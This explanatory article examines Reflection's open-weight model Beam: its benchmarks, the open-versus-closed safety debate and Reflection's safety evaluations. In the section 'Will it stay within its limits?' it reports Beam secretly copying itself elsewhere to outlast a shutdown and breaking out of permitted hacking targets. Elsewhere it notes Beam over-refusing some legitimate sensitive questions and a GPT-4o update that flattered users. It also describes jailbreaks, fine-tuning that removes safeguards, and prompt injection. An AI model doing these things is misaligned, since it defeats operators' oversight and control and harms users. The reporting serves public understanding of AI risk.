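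On ability, Beam is behind. In January 2026 Antonoglou had said in Davos that Reflection hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" that year, as Heath (2026), in *Inside Reflection*, reported. The scores Reflection published in October show that Beam was not that model. They include Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks:

| Model | Developer | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
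|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 90.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 88.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | 81.0 |
| Beam | Reflection, US | 80.1 |

Beam failed about twice as often as DeepSeek's model. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 44.4, nearly 30 points behind DeepSeek and level with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai had already replaced with GLM-5.3 in August.

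Meta released Muse Spark Open the day before Beam's weights came out, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Meta's model the best American open model "by quite some margin". It uses 42 billion parameters per token, nearly twice as many as Beam, so Beam may still be the better choice when cost matters most. Lambert considered both releases important. Without them, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

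There is still little independent evidence of Beam's ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its general index on 27 October, in which tests with private questions or answers count for most of the score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led the models with released weights at 32 points, compared with 58 for the best closed model. The written results do not mention Beam, which scored no higher than 32 if it was included.

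Other American developers have since moved ahead. In December, Lambert (2026) said in *Podcast #21* that Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, scored about 38 on the same index, and that the previous American leader was Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small.

Antonoglou now calls Beam a "workhorse", a mid-sized model for everyday coding and agent work. This is a reasonable product, but the aim he stated in January was different. Early in the year he also told Turing Post that people do not use open models that are less powerful than the alternatives, asking "Why would they?" But Beam's pitch depends on many customers accepting a somewhat weaker model if each finished task costs less.

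He has said that adoption is the only measure that matters, and one advantage Beam has there is being a Western model. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, even when the Chinese models come out first.

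## What has he said about safety, and are open models safer?

Antonoglou also argues that opening frontier models makes them safer. He made this argument in his early 2026 interview with Turing Post, where he described his worries about AI.

When the interviewer asked what concerned him as a builder of powerful systems, Antonoglou said he worried mainly that most people were losing access to the technology. He pointed to "a significant concentration of power in the hands of the closed labs" and felt "almost a moral obligation" to build open models so that researchers outside those labs could take part.

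In the published interview, which Turing Post edited and condensed, he says nothing about people using models to cause harm on purpose, AI that resists human control, regulation, or a pause in development. He comes closest when he warns that agents with access to a computer "can do things you didn't expect, even if you're a world expert". Reflection's technical report on Beam, which lists him among its contributors, covers misuse and loss of control at length, so the company has a position on both.

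Open weights would only partly reduce the concentration of power. They let anyone use and study a frontier model, but very few organisations can afford to train one. They also give criminals access, a drawback he did not discuss.

### More testers, but no recall

Antonoglou compares open models with open-source software, which he says "tends to be safer because more eyes are on the code". Researchers around the world test an open model, find its blind spots and work out how to fix them. AlphaGo's history supports the claim that outsiders find blind spots, since Lee Sedol exposed AlphaGo's.

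With access to the weights, scientists can also examine a model's internal workings, or retrain it and see what changes, which they can't do through a chatbot. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

The comparison with software is weaker for fixing the flaws testers find. A software developer who learns of a flaw can publish a patch, and users who install it are protected. Reflection can release a better version of Beam, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done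 the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

Whether a fix works also depends on whether users want it. A bank whose agent leaks customer data will switch to a safer version, but someone who wants help writing malware will keep the old one or remove its safeguards. Developers of closed models can screen requests, watch for misuse and ban customers, but anyone running an open model can switch off the filters that came with it. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open text models, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

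Open models tend to refuse fewer dangerous requests, even before anyone tampers with them. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests 52 models on 542 biology prompts written by specialists. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous requests, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

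SecureBio also saw closed models change in the three months it spent finishing the work. Google added refusals to the service customers use to access Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% with no loss on harmless ones. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing less. Developers of closed models can therefore strengthen or weaken safeguards for everyone at once, and users have to trust the developers to strengthen them.

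Antonoglou's argument therefore works best for accidents and worst for deliberate misuse. Outside testing helps with both, but the people running the model want the fix only for accidents.

It is hard to measure how much harm open models do in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally monitor the use of these models, so researchers struggle to track where copies spread and what people do with them. Some people have fine-tuned open models for malicious tasks, but that does not show how much damage those models cause.

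### OpenClaw

Turing Post's interviewer offered OpenClaw as a counterexample. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model operate a person's computer, and it had recently become known for agents that misbehaved in public. Without naming a particular incident, Antonoglou replied that it "was a good thing" and an example of openness working correctly. He said people inside the big labs already knew that such systems need careful handling but had not told anyone else. He added that researchers were now looking for ways to make agents safer, and predicted that "only good things will come out of it".

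OpenClaw is a harness, not a language model. A harness is software that carries out a model's instructions on the computer and reports the results back to it. The model can be open or closed. If a closed model deletes someone's files through OpenClaw, the accident is not evidence for or against the safety of open models.

The comparison with open-source software fits OpenClaw well because it is software. Suppose an agent deletes a folder its owner wanted. A programmer can add a rule that the harness must ask before deleting anything, and other users have good reason to install the update. But nobody can add a rule to a downloaded model that will bind a person who wants to break it.

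He is right that people learn things from public failures that the labs had kept to themselves. But a lab can publish what it knows about dangerous agent behaviour without publishing its weights, so this is an argument for disclosure more than for open models. His phrase "only good things" also leaves out the people whose computers the agents damaged.

### How Reflection trained Beam to refuse

Reflection trained two versions of Beam from the same pre-trained model. One went through the large reinforcement learning run and became good at agent work. The other, the safety teacher, learned when to refuse. Reflection then merged them through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate its teachers. The distillation was "on-policy", meaning that the student generated its own answers and training moved its choice of each token towards the one a teacher would have made.

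Reflection began training the safety teacher with worked examples. To produce them, it gave a model its safety policy and a request, and the model wrote several answers, each with its reasoning. A judge model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and another model rewrote the rest so that the reasoning did not recite the policy. Reflection left the policy out during training, so the safety teacher had to learn its principles without seeing the text.

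Reinforcement learning followed, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. The model earned a reward for refusing a harmful request or steering the user towards something safe, and for answering a harmless one. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during this stage, but helpful answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Merging the models then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised helpful answers by 9.9%. If each figure is relative to the stage before it, the combined effect is

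refusals: 1.083 × 0.956 ≈ 1.035

helpful answers: 0.895 × 1.099 ≈ 0.984

or about 3.5% more refusals and 1.6% fewer helpful answers. The merge kept less than half of the gain in refusals, but it recovered most of the lost helpfulness.

This training teaches Beam to withhold information, and fine-tuning can reverse that. A sturdier approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out a whole scientific field can produce safeguards that last longer under tampering, although results vary. One team's filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Another team's attempt on gpt-oss did not work.

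Reflection filtered sexual content, personal data and practical hacking material such as malware code out of Beam's training data. It postponed filters tailored to individual harms until future models, so Beam knows a lot about dangerous biology. On a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, narrowly the highest of 13 open models. The median expert scored below 31% on questions from their own area.

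Reflection's safety chapter does not describe any test of whether fine-tuning can remove Beam's refusals. Casper and colleagues consider tests of tampering necessary for judging the real-world risks of open models. This omission is the most serious gap in the evidence because Reflection invites everyone to modify its model.

### Does Beam refuse more than other open models?

Reflection claims that Beam has the highest refusal rate on harmful requests of any open model "on the Pareto frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other tested model is better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The qualification adds very little, because a model with the highest refusal rate is always on the frontier, even if it refuses every request.

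The figures come from Iris Safety Evaluations, a test suite that Reflection built. It contains 100 conversations, written by people, in each of 15 categories, from fraud to biological weapons. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and answered 81.5% of the harmless ones. Reflection used the suite to guide Beam's development, and the reward in its safety training followed a similar scoring rule, so Beam had an advantage over its rivals here. Its lead disappears in several other tests:

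| Test | Who built it | Beam | Best open model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | Reflection | 88.9% | Beam |
| Dangerous biology prompts refused (BioTIER) | SecureBio | 64.6% | Muse Glimmer, 77.1% |
| Agent tasks where the model gave in to a malicious user (lower is better) | Reflection, with open-source tools | 14.5% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 4.4% |
| Agent tasks where the model obeyed instructions hidden in its data (lower is better) | Adapted from AgentDojo, a public benchmark | 3.1% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, 0.0% |

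Reflection ran all four tests itself. Beam came sixth of 13 in the test with a malicious user, which matters for a model sold mainly for agent work. The rate for hidden instructions fell to 0.3% when Reflection told Beam to treat retrieved material as data, not commands.

The BioTIER result is still good. Only Muse Glimmer, Beam and gpt-oss-120b refused more than 60% of the dangerous prompts, and none of the other ten models refused more than 36%. Beam also answered 97.2% of the harmless biology questions. All three of the top models are open, whereas SecureBio had found no open model that refused even half of the dangerous prompts. Reflection's scores may not be fully comparable with SecureBio's, since Reflection set every model to its highest reasoning effort and used its own panel of three models to classify the answers.

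Beam's caution makes it less useful for some legitimate work. In Reflection's own tests, it failed to answer about one in eight clearly harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and nearly three in ten that were sensitive but permissible. A nurse asking about overdoses, for example, might not get an answer. But it refused only 2.3% of a sample of 100,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, which is typical of open models.

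Outside testers found that repeated attempts often get past these refusals. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran an automated attacker against Beam, allowing up to 200 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios, but in most of those on hacking, influence operations and other harmful content. The attacker only wrote prompts, while a person with the weights can also retrain the model.

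### What could a misuser do with it?

Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. It uses "Limited" to mean that Beam does not materially expand the threats that comparable open models already pose.

For biology, the company ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. They had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, with only a model to help them. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points.

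Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is too small to support that. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. No group worked without AI, so the trial could compare Beam with Kimi but could not measure how much either helps. The participants also used Beam with its refusals intact.

The evidence on hacking is better because an outside company, Irregular, did its own testing. Beam succeeded at 43% to 60% of individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the longer scenarios that resemble a real intrusion. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help on narrow tasks but did not materially change the threat.

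Comparing a model with what is already available is a reasonable way to decide on one release. SecureBio makes a related point, warning that closed models' safeguards achieve little if capable, permissive open models are free to download. But each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Ten developers could each add a little to what open models can do, correctly call their own contributions small, and together make attacks much easier.

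### Will it stay within its limits?

Reflection also tested Beam in 320 simulated runs, each of which gave it an ordinary task and a chance to weaken some form of control over it. Beam never resisted shutdown or disabled oversight in the runs that Reflection counted.

In one scenario, though, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish its job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could continue, and did not tell anyone. It usually noted beforehand that this was not allowed. This was one of three scenarios on unauthorised persistence, and it accounted for all of the group's overall violation rate of 0.3. If the three counted about equally, Beam must have done this in most runs of that scenario. Reflection stresses that Beam's written reasoning was about completing the task, not preserving itself. That is somewhat reassuring about its motives,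 but an operator would still have an unauthorised copy.

Gray Swan found something similar in a hacking exercise. Beam stayed within the permitted targets in all five attempts when it could win that way. When it could win only by breaking out, it did so in four of five attempts. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce this behaviour, though neither test establishes the cause.

Models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, so Reflection has also put Beam in charge of a real vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. It did this with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in live deployments. Beam finds suppliers, sets prices and takes requests from employees over Slack. In a planned second phase, Beam will issue its own currency and make loans, and some participants may try to cheat it.

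Live trials like this let people try tricks that benchmark designers might not think of. Fortune (2026) reported that when Andon Labs set up another agent, Vendo, for about 25 journalists, one of them forged a letter on hotel stationery to make a request look official. Vendo turned it down, along with requests for firearms. In the New York trial, Andon Labs caps Beam's spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. These controls are separate from the model, so anyone who downloads Beam has to set up their own.
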